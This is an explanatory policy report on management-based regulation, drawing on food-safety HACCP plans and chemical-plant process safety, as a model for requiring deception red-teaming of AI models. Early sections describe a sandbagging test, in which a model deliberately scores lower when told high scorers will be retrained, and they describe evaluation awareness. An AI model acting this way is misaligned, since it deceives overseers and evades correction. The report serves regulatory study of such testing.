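# Management-based regulation as a model for requiring adversarial testing of AI for deception without pass marks

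## Requiring firms to manage a risk when its outcome cannot be measured

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse a risk, plan against it, control it and document what it did, but lets the firm choose its own methods and target levels. In the United States, chemical plants have worked under a rule of this kind since 1992, and meat and poultry plants since the late 1990s. In both industries, regulators wanted firms to reduce a danger but had no good way to measure whether it had gone down at each firm.

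Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty when the danger is deception. A legislature can order developers to test their models for deception before release. But it cannot add the usual pass mark, a measured result fixed in advance by the rule, because nobody can yet say what score on what test would show a model to be safe. Without a pass mark, a testing duty might still push developers to find and fix problems, but it might also lead to paper compliance, in which firms produce documents that satisfy the rule without changing their conduct or the risk.

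### Deception and how testers look for it

Deception here means behaviour by which a model leads its developers, testers or users to false beliefs. For example, a model might hide a step it took or deliberately do badly on a test. Mistakes can also lead people to false beliefs, so testers look for a pattern that mistakes do not explain, such as falsehoods that appear only when the situation rewards misleading someone.

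Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a search for inputs, settings or situations in which a model behaves harmfully. It differs from measuring a model's average performance on a fixed list of questions.

In a simple deception test, with invented numbers, testers give a model an arithmetic exam on which it normally scores 95 out of 100. They then repeat the exam, and the only change is a memo, placed among the files the model can read, stating that the developer will retrain any model that scores above 50. If the score drops to 45 only when the memo is there, the most likely explanation is that the model underperformed on purpose, and anyone who relied on the lower score would underestimate what the model can do.

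A pass mark for this test would have to state how often the score may collapse. There is no accepted argument that 3 runs out of 100 would be tolerable, or that 1 in 100 would be. Even zero collapses would not be conclusive, since the model may have recognised the memo as a prop. A model's recognition that it is under test is called evaluation awareness, and it can change how the model behaves.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, borrows a distinction between reliability and validity from the measurement scholars Jacobs and Wallach. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results under similar conditions, and valid if it measures what its users want to measure. The memo test could return 3 in 100 every week for a year without showing how often the model deceives people who are not testing it.

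### Where a rule can intervene

Lawmakers who cannot require a particular result can regulate other stages of a firm's work. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide what any organisation does into planning, acting and output. They count as output both the products a firm sells and its side effects on others, such as pollution or injuries.

A prescriptive rule governs the acting stage by naming the technology or step that the firm must use. A rule with a pass mark, which regulatory scholars call a performance standard, governs output. Management-based rules govern planning, in the hope that better planning will improve the firm's actions and output.

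Each of these choices requires the government to know something different. To prescribe a technology sensibly, officials must know what works across most of the firms they regulate. To enforce a pass mark, they must be able to measure the output at a reasonable cost. Planning rules are for cases where officials can do neither and the firm is better placed to find out what works. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the same conditions may also make it harder for officials to tell good management from bad.

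### Four types of rule

A rule that simply makes a firm pay for the harm it causes does not fit obviously into any of the three stages. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, found a place for such rules in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules into four types by whether they command an action (means) or a result (ends), and whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the ultimate problem (macro).

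Offshore oil regulation uses all four against roughly the same hazard, damage to the sea around a platform. The committee gives three examples: a required technology for separating oil from water, a limit on the oil concentration in a platform's discharge, and operators' liability for spills under the Oil Pollution Act and the Clean Water Act. *Rule Design* (Coglianese 2024) gives the fourth, a requirement that US offshore drilling operators carry out their own hazard analysis and run a safety and environmental management system. The right-hand column below applies the same scheme to deception, using illustrative entries that are not taken from any statute.

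| Type of rule | Offshore oil | Deception by an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-means (prescriptive) | Install a particular oil–water separator | Run a named set of test scenarios before release |
| Micro-ends (performance standard) | Keep the oil concentration in discharges below a limit | Show deception in no more than a stated share of runs on a named test |
| Macro-means (management-based) | Analyse the operation's hazards and run a safety management system | Analyse how the model could deceive, plan and run adversarial tests, act on the findings, keep records |
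| Macro-ends (general duty or liability) | Pay for the harm if a spill occurs | Pay for the harm if the model's deception injures someone |

A rule that developers must red-team their models could be any of three types. It is prescriptive if the regulator supplies the scenarios, in which case developers may prepare their models for those scenarios in particular. It is a performance standard if it sets a maximum failure rate. It is management-based if developers must work out for themselves where their models might deceive and design the tests accordingly.

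In practice, regulators combine the types of regulation. In a talk titled *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Coglianese (2019) reported that regulators used all of them, including prescriptive rules, in every case the committee studied: pipelines in the United States and Canada, and offshore oil in US waters and the North Sea.

Some professionals use "performance-based" to mean a rule with a numerical target, while others use it to mean a required management system, as the National Academies committee complains. The term is also used loosely in AI policy. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines performance-based regulation as specifying results, which may take the form of metrics or only of principles. Under that definition, "a model must not deceive its users" is a performance-based rule even though it contains no measurement, whereas under the committee's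 scheme it is a general duty.

### What counts as management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer define management-based regulation as requiring firms to do their own planning and internal rule-making toward a public goal that the government has chosen, without specifying the technology or a particular level of social outcome. The regulator sets criteria for the plan. Typically, the plan should identify hazards, state what the firm will do about them, set up procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, provide for staff training, and include a way to evaluate and improve the whole arrangement. Most such rules also require the firm to carry out its plan, though a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires only planning. Some regulators approve plans in advance, and others look at them only during inspections.

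Management-based regulation can still include numerical limits. Many food producers must run a planning and monitoring system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), under which the firm sets a critical limit, such as a temperature, for each step where it controls a hazard. The firm must be able to defend its choice of limit, and an inspector can check whether the firm kept to it. Process safety management (PSM), the 1992 US workplace safety rule for dangerous chemical processes, similarly requires hazard analysis and written procedures but leaves their content largely to the plant.

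*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* says the regulator penalises a firm for failing to produce the required plan or failing to abide by it. Applied to deception, this means a developer breaks the rule if it skips tests in its own plan, even if no harm follows, but not merely because a model it tested as planned later deceives somebody. Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, the committee's staff director, explain in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) that these rules do not require a firm to demonstrate that it has reduced the risk, because it could hardly do so when the aim is to prevent rare catastrophes.

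A rule that is flexible about results can also be quite strict about effort. The National Academies committee observes that management-based rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves"; a firm may not replace the risk analysis with something it prefers. Legislators can also add a minimum effort requirement, which sets a minimum for the testing done (time, access to the model, staff, methods) rather than for the result.

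### Disclosure, voluntary standards and liability

Three other instruments look similar from a distance, and AI policy debates often run them together with management-based regulation.

Whether a disclosure rule counts as management-based regulation depends on its purpose. If legislators want an informed public, the rule succeeds once the information is published. If they expect managers to behave differently after having to collect the figures, Coglianese and Lazer would call the rule an elementary form of management-based regulation. The full form also requires the firm to build plans and procedures on what it learned. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) proposes requiring developers to document whether they have protocols for shutting down their most advanced systems, and if so, which ones. Read literally, this requirement would let a developer with no protocol comply by writing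 that it has none, whereas a management-based rule would require it to create one.

Voluntary management standards can differ from a management-based rule only in lacking legal force. The international standard ISO 14001 and the European Commission's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, both voluntary, set out how a firm should manage its environmental effects. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, group a binding US Clean Air Act provision on chemical accidents with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own initiative. They call both "management-based strategies" rather than "regulation" because the name has to cover voluntary schemes too. A voluntary scheme works where a firm expects to gain from planning and from acting on the plan, as when looking for pollution reveals wasted material. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that some firms join for the publicity, tempted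 to "have their cake and pollute too". A voluntary scheme for deception testing would depend on what a developer does with a finding that delays a profitable release, and in that case the developer's interest may well conflict with the public's.

General duties and liability differ most from planning rules. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, without specifying how. Such a duty can shape conduct in advance, and the National Academies committee gives the example of the signs cleaners put out on wet floors. But firms are usually penalised after an accident. They may assume they will not have one, or know that bankruptcy limits their losses, and the committee considers after-the-fact penalties unacceptable as the only control on catastrophic harm. Deception adds another problem, because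 if it succeeds, there may be no one who knows there is anything to sue over.

### Where the idea came from

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982, reissued 2002) gave an early version of management-based regulation. It attacked much rule-bound regulation as unreasonable and considered private regulation, mandatory disclosure and liability as indirect alternatives. Bardach and Kagan called making firms regulate themselves "mandated self-regulation".

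The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite worked out a more detailed scheme in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). The government compels each company to write rules suited to its circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups may comment. The company then pays for an internal inspection group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors audit that group's independence and toughness. A breach of the company's own rules is punishable by law.

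His case rested on the claim that companies can inspect themselves better than the state can. In 1968 the US association of securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members; the following year the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. In one Australian drug plant, three company inspectors came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while a single government inspector came once a year for a day. These figures show how often and how long people inspected, not how well. In one anecdote that does bear on how well people test, a quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff were marking weak batches of a drug as full strength because they assumed the test had gone wrong, so he slipped understrength samples in among the real ones to see whether staff would report them. The AI equivalent is a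 planted-flaw exercise, in which someone gives a model a known hidden defect and testers who have not been told what it is try to find it.

Braithwaite did not think that ability implied willingness. He wrote that companies would commonly ignore internal recommendations that cost them money beyond the short term. He proposed requiring the head of the compliance group to report to the agency whenever management overruled the group, with criminal liability for failing to do so.

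Coglianese and Lazer named the approach "management-based regulation" in 2003. By then governments had tried versions of it in Australian workplace safety, American mines and British railways, apparently without much awareness of one another, and scholars had used half a dozen other names for it. Their definition is broader than Braithwaite's because it doesn't require the agency to approve anything in advance and allows outside auditors to do some of the checking. They also shifted the discussion from advocating such rules to examining when they work better than the alternatives.

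Proposals to apply management-based regulation to AI red-teaming are recent. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI in general should be regulated this way because it is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They list "red-teaming", or adversarial testing, during a model's training among the practices a regulator could require of firms, along with risk analysis, auditing, staff training, monitoring and documentation. They leave regulators to decide how demanding each requirement should be and how precisely the rule should spell it out.

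## How food safety plans work and what they achieved

In October 1996 a large outbreak of foodborne illness in the United States was linked to apple juice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a public meeting that December, and a federal advisory committee on food microbiology then recommended that juice makers run HACCP systems and that those systems cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000. Shellee Anderson, an FDA food technologist who specialised in writing regulations, gives this account in Food Safety Magazine. FDA adopted both recommendations in 2001.

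Much of the evidence that management-based rules work comes from food safety. But the juice rule combines a planning duty with a pass mark, as did the US rule for meat and poultry, so their results are weaker evidence for a planning duty alone.

### Apple juice in seven steps

HACCP has seven principles: hazard analysis, critical control points, critical limits, monitoring, corrective action, verification and records. FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004) applies them to an imaginary plant that presses fresh apples, pasteurises the juice and sells it refrigerated in plastic bottles.

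The plant's team starts by listing what could go wrong at each step, from the delivery of the apples to the shipping of the bottles, and identifies four possible hazards. The apples may carry microbes, in particular the bacterium E. coli O157:H7 and the parasite Cryptosporidium parvum. Mouldy fruit may contain patulin, a toxin. The grinder may shed bits of metal, and there may be pesticide residues.

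The team then decides which of these hazards are "reasonably likely to occur". The rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001), defines these as hazards for which a prudent processor would set up controls, based on experience, illness data or scientific reports. In FDA's example, the team keeps three hazards and drops the fourth, pesticides, because unapproved residues are uncommon in US produce and seldom do serious harm.

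Next it identifies the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. The grinder creates the metal hazard but is not a critical control point, because a screen further down the line catches the fragments. Pasteurisation controls the microbes but does not destroy patulin, so the plant has to keep bad apples out earlier. It refuses deliveries that lack a supplier's guarantee against fallen fruit and removes damaged apples from the belt.

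The table shows the whole plan, following the pasteuriser from the third principle onwards.

| Principle | In the apple juice plan | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Microbes, patulin and metal need controls; pesticides do not | The plant's trained employee or consultant |
| Critical control points | Receiving, culling, screening, pasteurising | The plant |
| Critical limits | At least 160°F for at least 6 seconds | The plant, but the treatment must achieve the 100,000-fold reduction that FDA requires |
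| Monitoring | Record temperature continuously and look at it hourly; check the pump setting daily | The plant |
| Corrective action | Hold the affected juice, then reprocess it, destroy it or divert it to non-food use; adjust the pasteuriser | The plant writes the steps; the rule requires it to keep harmful juice off the market and correct the cause |
| Verification | Check the temperature recorder against a thermometer daily; test the flow rate monthly | The plant sets these intervals; the rule requires a review of monitoring records within seven days |
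| Records | Operator's log, temperature chart, calibration records | The rule requires actual values, entered when someone observes them and signed or initialled |

Besides checking the log to see whether the plant followed its plan, verification includes what the rule calls validation, which means checking whether the plan would control the hazard if the plant followed it. A trained person must repeat validation at least once a year and whenever a relevant change occurs, such as a new source of fruit or new software.

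A plant breaks the law if it doesn't have and carry out an adequate system, even if nobody finds microbes in its juice. Under the rule, the juice counts as adulterated, the legal term for food unfit for sale.

### Where the numbers come from

Food scientists call a 100,000-fold reduction in microbes a "5-log" reduction, since each "log" is a factor of ten. In an example from FDA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis and Initial Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1998), juice with 1,000 microbes per gallon before treatment would have 0.01 per gallon afterwards, or one in every hundred gallons.

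The rule requires a 5-log reduction in microbes, so the number left in the juice still depends on how many the fruit carried. Juice that started with a million microbes per gallon would end up with ten. FDA did not regard five as a natural boundary between safe and unsafe. In 1998 it invited evidence on whether a 3-log or a 7-log reduction would suit particular juices better, and on whether to set a minimum acceptable risk instead. It kept the 5-log figure its advisers had recommended.

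The temperature and time come from laboratory studies. The National Food Processors Association, a trade body, found that 3 seconds at 160°F achieved a 5-log reduction of three kinds of bacteria in apple, orange and white grape juice. A University of Wisconsin study confirmed this for E. coli O157:H7 in apple cider. Neither study tested Cryptosporidium, which may tolerate more heat. Because the data were limited, FDA cautiously recommended 6 seconds at 160°F for apple juice. It also offered shorter treatments at higher temperatures, down to 0.3 seconds at 180°F, with each extra 5°F roughly halving the time.

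These recommendations are not binding, so a plant can use ultraviolet light or high pressure if it shows that the method achieves the same reduction. FDA advises plants to consult a "process authority", an expert in controlling microbes in food, who may work for the plant, a university or even the company that sold it the equipment. Whichever method it uses, the plant has to support its critical limit with measurements of how many microbes the treatment kills.

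Some citrus processors can't do this in the usual way because they sanitise the peel and leave the juice untreated, so FDA makes them test the finished product. They must test one 20-millilitre sample per 1,000 gallons (at smaller plants, at least one every five working days) for ordinary E. coli, whose presence suggests that the treatment may have failed. If two of seven consecutive tests are positive, the controls count as inadequate under the rule, and the plant must treat the juice directly until it has fixed the problem.

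FDA could calculate how often this trigger would wrongly flag properly treated juice. Such juice would fail by chance in about 1 in 1,000 runs of seven tests. Two positives in 17 tests would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000, so FDA recommends treating that result only as a possible early warning. To calculate these rates, FDA needed to know how often the test comes back positive when nothing is wrong.

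### Whether the rules reduced illness

The best-designed estimate for juice comes from Minor and Parrett (2017), *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*. They used data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year associated with products containing juice, and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

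Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that juice illnesses fell by 50 per cent while illnesses from a comparable food fell by 20 per cent. The estimated effect of the rule would be the difference, 30 percentage points. This removes influences common to both groups, such as better reporting or greater public awareness. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

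The fall in illnesses that Minor and Parrett estimate is also too large to be a fall in reported outbreak cases alone. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, a review of outbreaks reported to the CDC, counted 21 outbreaks and 1,366 illnesses over eleven years. Even if all those illnesses had occurred in the seven years before the rule took effect, they would average only about 195 a year. The estimate must therefore reflect a wider definition of juice-related illness, an allowance for unreported cases, or a projection that illness would have risen without the rule.

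It is harder to tell which part of the rule produced the results. From late 1998, before HACCP became compulsory, juice makers had to put a warning label on any packaged juice that had not received the 5-log treatment. In its 1998 analysis, FDA assumed that all the plants due to come under HACCP would start treating their juice immediately to avoid the label, though it admitted it had no information on what particular firms would do.

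The overall estimate is consistent with two explanations for the fall in illness after the HACCP deadlines, which arrived between 2002 and 2004 depending on the size of the firm. If FDA's assumption was right, most plants already met the pass mark by then, and the fall would be evidence for planning, monitoring and record-keeping. If many plants were still selling untreated juice with a label, the HACCP rule forced them to treat it because a label was no longer enough, and much of the benefit may have come from the pass mark.

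The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sampled meat and poultry products for Salmonella before and after it introduced HACCP in the late 1990s. Contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, according to figures that Coglianese and Lazer collected in *Management-Based Regulation*. These changes are large, and USDA measured contamination directly. But there was no comparison group, so the figures cannot separate the effect of HACCP plans from that of the Salmonella standards USDA introduced with them, or from changes that slaughterhouses would have made anyway.

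Less Salmonella in meat should mean fewer sick people, and the trend in illness is consistent with that. The combined rate of the seven bacterial infections that the CDC tracked fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. But people catch these infections from many sources, including foods that HACCP did not cover. Seafood came under HACCP at about the same time, but FDA did not track its contamination in the same way. FDA reported better sanitary practices, which is encouraging but weak evidence about how many people fell ill.

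### What inspectors found in the plans

The planning duty may not have caused these improvements. If it had, one would expect most plants to have had decent plans, and reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggest that they did not. Coglianese and Lazer summarise the GAO's findings.

USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant HACCP violations in 44 of them. In 42, the hazard analysis, on which the other six HACCP steps depend, was incomplete. The reviews covered slightly under 1 per cent of the plants that USDA inspects, and the failure rate may not apply to the rest unless the department chose the 47 at random.

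USDA keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant under its jurisdiction, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, because judging the plan itself takes expertise in how microbes get into food. Officials in USDA's two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas, so a plant could follow a deficient plan for years even with an inspector on site.

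FDA visited each seafood processor only about once a year and examined a single product line, usually a high-risk one. In about half of the visits the line was not running, so inspectors reviewed paperwork instead. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

Salmonella contamination in meat fell even though reviewers in the same years found incomplete hazard analyses in nearly every plant they examined closely. Perhaps a rough analysis captures most of the benefit, because the main hazards in a slaughterhouse are well known and a plant can miss a minor one without much harm. Or perhaps the plants improved because USDA was testing their meat. The available figures do not rule out this second explanation, which would weaken the case for a rule that relies on planning alone.

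### The pass marks inside the plans

FDA presented the juice rule as flexible. In the preamble to the final rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001), it argued that no two processors use the same ingredients, methods and buildings, so each should identify its own hazards and controls. It rejected more frequent inspections as the main strategy because they would shift responsibility for safety from the processor to the government. It also decided against requiring pasteurisation, which it had warned in 1998 would discourage new technology and address only one type of hazard.

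Some in the industry saw the same rule as rigid. According to an article in Food Safety Magazine, they complained that prescriptive juice regulations had taken control of important parts of the process away from processors. The article calls this view short-sighted.

Both descriptions are partly true. A plant can decide how to keep metal out of its juice and how often to check the screen. It can also choose how to kill microbes, but the required reduction is fixed, and even a thoughtful hazard analysis would not entitle the plant to settle for a 3-log reduction.

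The pass mark also makes the plan easier to enforce. Suppose a plant proposed to heat its juice to 150°F for one second. An inspector who doubted that this was enough could ask for the study showing a 5-log reduction, and would need no further argument if the plant had none. Without the 5-log requirement, the inspector would have to argue about what counts as adequate.

For meat and poultry, USDA required plans and also ran a testing programme with standards for Salmonella and E. coli. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the standards were not enough on their own because the programme took a limited number of samples and meat sometimes had to leave the plant before the laboratory results came back. Plans can cover the production that nobody samples, and tests can reveal when a plan that looks fine on paper is not working.

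Seafood is the nearest thing to a test of planning without such a standard. FDA's seafood rule has no equivalent of the 5-log requirement, though the agency does set limits for some contaminants, such as histamine in tuna. But the seafood programme also has the least evidence on outcomes, so it cannot show whether planning works just as well without a general pass mark. Weak inspection might explain a poor result as well as the lack of a pass mark would.

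Planning duties probably helped to reduce food contamination when regulators could also count microbes and hold firms to a standard. The food cases don't show whether such duties would help as much where nobody has a comparable measure, as with deception in AI models.

### When the Salmonella standard lost its force

USDA required meat plants to have food safety plans, but it also set a pass mark for Salmonella in ground beef, which allowed no more than 5 positive samples in a set of 53. The pass mark led to a dispute with Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that bought beef from other firms and ground it. After the company failed three sets of tests, USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, without whom a plant cannot legally operate.

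The company sued, and in *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the department had exceeded its powers. The meat inspection statute allowed USDA to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions. But Salmonella could have arrived in the beef that the company bought, so a failed test did not prove that its own plant was insanitary. Salmonella also did not make raw beef unlawful in itself, since ordinary cooking kills it.

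The court did not dispute the laboratory results, but it objected that the standard measured something for which the grinder was only partly responsible. USDA lost because its count of contaminated samples, though reliable, did not establish the particular failing that the statute punished.

USDA kept testing for Salmonella, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing a set of Salmonella tests. Instead, it treated a failure as a reason to look more closely at the plant's sanitation and HACCP plan. From 2006 USDA sorted plants into three categories by their results, and it later began publishing the names of poor performers, so publicity partly replaced the threat of closure as pressure on plants to improve.

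USDA could still apply the stricter approach to other microbes. It has treated E. coli O157:H7 in raw ground beef as an adulterant since 1994, so a plant may not sell a batch that tests positive, regardless of its food safety plan.

In August 2024 USDA proposed something similar for Salmonella in poultry. Raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey would have counted as adulterated if they contained at least 10 Salmonella cells per gram (or per millilitre of rinse) together with any detectable amount of a strain especially dangerous to people. The department withdrew the proposal in April 2025, saying that the comments warranted further consideration. It had also finalised a narrower limit for raw breaded stuffed chicken products, but postponed the start of testing from May to November 2025.

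The withdrawal left most raw poultry under the older system, in which USDA tests it and publishes how plants perform against the Salmonella standards. A plant that misses a standard can still sell its chicken.

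## How process safety management works in chemical plants

Regulators cannot test a refinery's safety the way they can test a bottle of juice, by having a laboratory count the microbes in it. A refinery that has run for ten years without an explosion may be well managed, or it may be that a single stuck valve could have caused a disaster at any time. Most plants will never have the kind of accident that regulators most want to prevent, so a clean record is weak evidence that a plant is safe. A clean result on a deception test is similarly inconclusive.

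After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators began looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents, according to *Management-Based Regulation*. In 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write what became the process safety management (PSM) rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The rule aims to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences, but it sets no maximum accident rate or tolerable probability of an explosion.

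### What the rule requires

The US regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to plants that hold at least a listed quantity of a dangerous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. A plant can avoid the rule by holding less. Guidance attached to the rule suggests this to small firms, since a smaller stock also limits how bad an accident can be.

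The core of PSM is the process hazard analysis, in which a team works out what could go wrong and what would stop it. The plant can choose one of six named methods or an equivalent. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through the process section by section and asks what would happen if there were more flow than intended, or less, or none. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts from an accident, such as a burst tank, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The plant can also use a simple checklist, though according to the guidance this can miss recent changes.

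Whichever method it uses, the team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the consequences if safeguards fail, human factors, and the location of the facility. It must have expertise in engineering and operations, and include at least one employee with experience of that process. These requirements set a minimum level of effort but leave the conclusions to the team. The team must also evaluate the possible effects on employees, but a qualitative evaluation is enough, so it need not estimate the probability of an accident.

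The plant must then resolve the team's recommendations, set a written schedule for the work, and document what it did. Four other elements keep the analysis connected to what happens in the plant.

| Element | When the duty arises | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis | Before a new facility starts up, then at least every five years | Identify, evaluate and control the hazards; resolve the team's recommendations |
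| Management of change | Before any change except a like-for-like replacement | Consider the technical basis, the effects on safety, changes to procedures, the time needed and who must authorise the change |
| Pre-startup safety review | Before dangerous chemicals enter a new facility, or one modified enough to change its written safety information | Confirm that equipment matches the design, procedures are adequate and operators have finished their training |
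| Incident investigation | Within 48 hours of a catastrophic release, or of an event that could reasonably have led to one | Report the contributing factors, resolve the recommendations and keep the report for five years |
| Compliance audit | At least every three years | Certify that it has checked whether its procedures are adequate and whether people follow them; correct the deficiencies |

PSM also relies on technical standards written by other bodies. Plants must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which include the codes of organisations such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. PSM has no pass mark for the safety of a whole plant, but engineers have agreed on standards for many of its parts. These give inspectors something definite to check, as the 5-log requirement does for juice.

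### Following one new pump through the rule

Suppose a plant wants to increase production by replacing the pump that feeds a reactor with a larger one. Because the new pump can deliver more liquid, the plant must put the replacement through management of change first. A pump that met the existing design specification would count as a "replacement in kind" and would need no review.

An engineer writes down the technical basis for the change, and a small team considers its effects on safety. The team borrows the HAZOP method and asks what would happen if the flow were too high, although PSM does not require a complete new hazard analysis for every modification. The reactor's relief valve opens when the pressure climbs, but the team finds that the pump could now fill the reactor faster than the valve could handle. It recommends a larger valve and a device that stops the pump when the liquid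 level gets too high. The plant updates its drawings and flow limits, rewrites the operating procedure, and trains the operators and maintenance workers whose jobs the change affects.

The new flow limits change the plant's written safety information, so the plant must also carry out a pre-startup review. Before the plant puts chemicals into the modified system, someone must confirm that the contractor has fitted the larger valve, that the new procedure is in place and that the operators have completed their training.

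Four months later the liquid rises too high and the automatic shut-off fails, but an operator notices and stops the pump by hand before anything escapes. The plant still has to investigate, because the event could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. The investigators find that nobody had added the shut-off device to the maintenance schedule. The plant corrects this, and the next hazard analysis has to take the incident into account.

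At the next audit, someone familiar with the process looks at a sample of recent changes, including the one to the pump, and checks whether the plant followed its own procedures. PSM does not require the auditor to come from outside the company.

The plant could have completed all of these steps and still got the engineering wrong, for example by deciding that the old relief valve was big enough when it was not. An inspector might well have missed that mistake, for the same reason that USDA's inspectors could not judge food safety plans. Even so, management of change requires the plant to check whether its old analysis still holds, and an AI developer would have to do the same after retraining a model it had already tested.

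### EPA's Risk Management Program

OSHA's rule protects workers, while a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), protects the environment and people who live nearby. EPA issued it in 1996 under the same 1990 legislation. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the programme, describes the accident-prevention duties in the programme's strictest tier as "fundamentally identical" to PSM. The two agencies coordinated their requirements so that a firm could satisfy both with one management system.

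EPA adds duties that concern the surrounding community. A facility must analyse its worst-case release, review its accident history and coordinate its emergency procedures with local responders. It must also send EPA a risk management plan, which summarises its programme. These plans give EPA data on accidents across the country.

The programme has three tiers, with fewer requirements for facilities that pose less danger to the public. The lightest tier applies to a process that has had no accident with off-site consequences in the previous five years and has no schools, hospitals or similar places within reach of its worst-case release. The middle tier, which EPA designed largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses, requires a hazard assessment and a prevention programme, but not management of change or pre-startup reviews. Processes covered by PSM go into the strictest tier unless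 they qualify for the lightest.

### The Texas City explosion

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had been subject to PSM for more than a decade when one of its units exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, published its findings in 2007.

Operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped liquid in for hours while almost none flowed out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overfilled, and liquid erupted from a vent stack that opened directly to the air. The vapour ignited. The people who died were contractors in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack.

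BP had carried out the hazard analysis that PSM required for the unit in 1993 and had revalidated it in 1998 and 2003. But the CSB found that these studies had not considered that an overfilled tower could send liquid to the vent stack. Operators had also let the liquid rise abnormally high during most of the tower's startups in the previous five years. The refinery had not investigated those episodes as near misses, though analysts could have learned from any of them what they had overlooked.

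BP's policy called for a safety review before this startup, including a check that non-essential people had left the area, but nobody carried out the review. The refinery was also slow to act on problems it had found. According to the CSB, at the end of 2004 the refinery had closed only about a third of the action items from its process safety incident investigations.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at all five of its US refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had often failed to correct process safety problems promptly, even after its own reviews and audits had identified them. It also found that BP's auditors had focused on whether the required management systems existed and paid too little attention to how well they worked.

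The panel's best-known finding was that BP had taken a drop in personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. These rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves without making an overfilled tower any less likely. The National Academies committee on which Coglianese served later said of offshore oil that reducing ordinary workplace injuries may have little discernible effect on the risk of explosions and fires. BP measured injuries reliably, but its injury rates were not a valid measure of explosion risk.

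Under PSM's management-of-change requirement, companies must review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The CSB also concluded that budget and staffing cuts had contributed to the deterioration at Texas City, and recommended that OSHA require the same kind of review for organisational changes. As of August 2026, the rule still doesn't mention them.

BP was violating the PSM rule at Texas City, so the explosion is not clear evidence of how well the rule works. OSHA fined the company about $21 million in 2005 for violations at the refinery, but only after the explosion. The CSB criticised OSHA for carrying out few thorough PSM inspections in the years before. Better enforcement might have made BP correct some of the violations in time. It would have been less likely to reveal the missing overfill scenario, because an inspector would have had to notice what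 three successive hazard analyses had missed.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

One disaster at a plant covered by PSM cannot show whether the rule works, because nobody knows how many disasters it has prevented elsewhere. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the committee's 2018 report, warns that it can be hard to tell how a regulation affects catastrophic risk in high-hazard industries. The committee found that claims about the merits of different types of regulation too often relied on anecdotes, and that systematic research into when each type works was lacking.

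Serious accidents are so rare that counting them may not show whether a rule works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry in one state averages one serious accident a year, and a new rule halves the risk. Over ten years the regulator would expect five accidents instead of ten. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer. For rarer events, a decade of data is almost useless. If a disaster happens once every twenty years on average, the chance of a decade without one is about 61 per cent. Halving the risk raises that chance only to 78 per cent, so ten years without a disaster would be likely either way.

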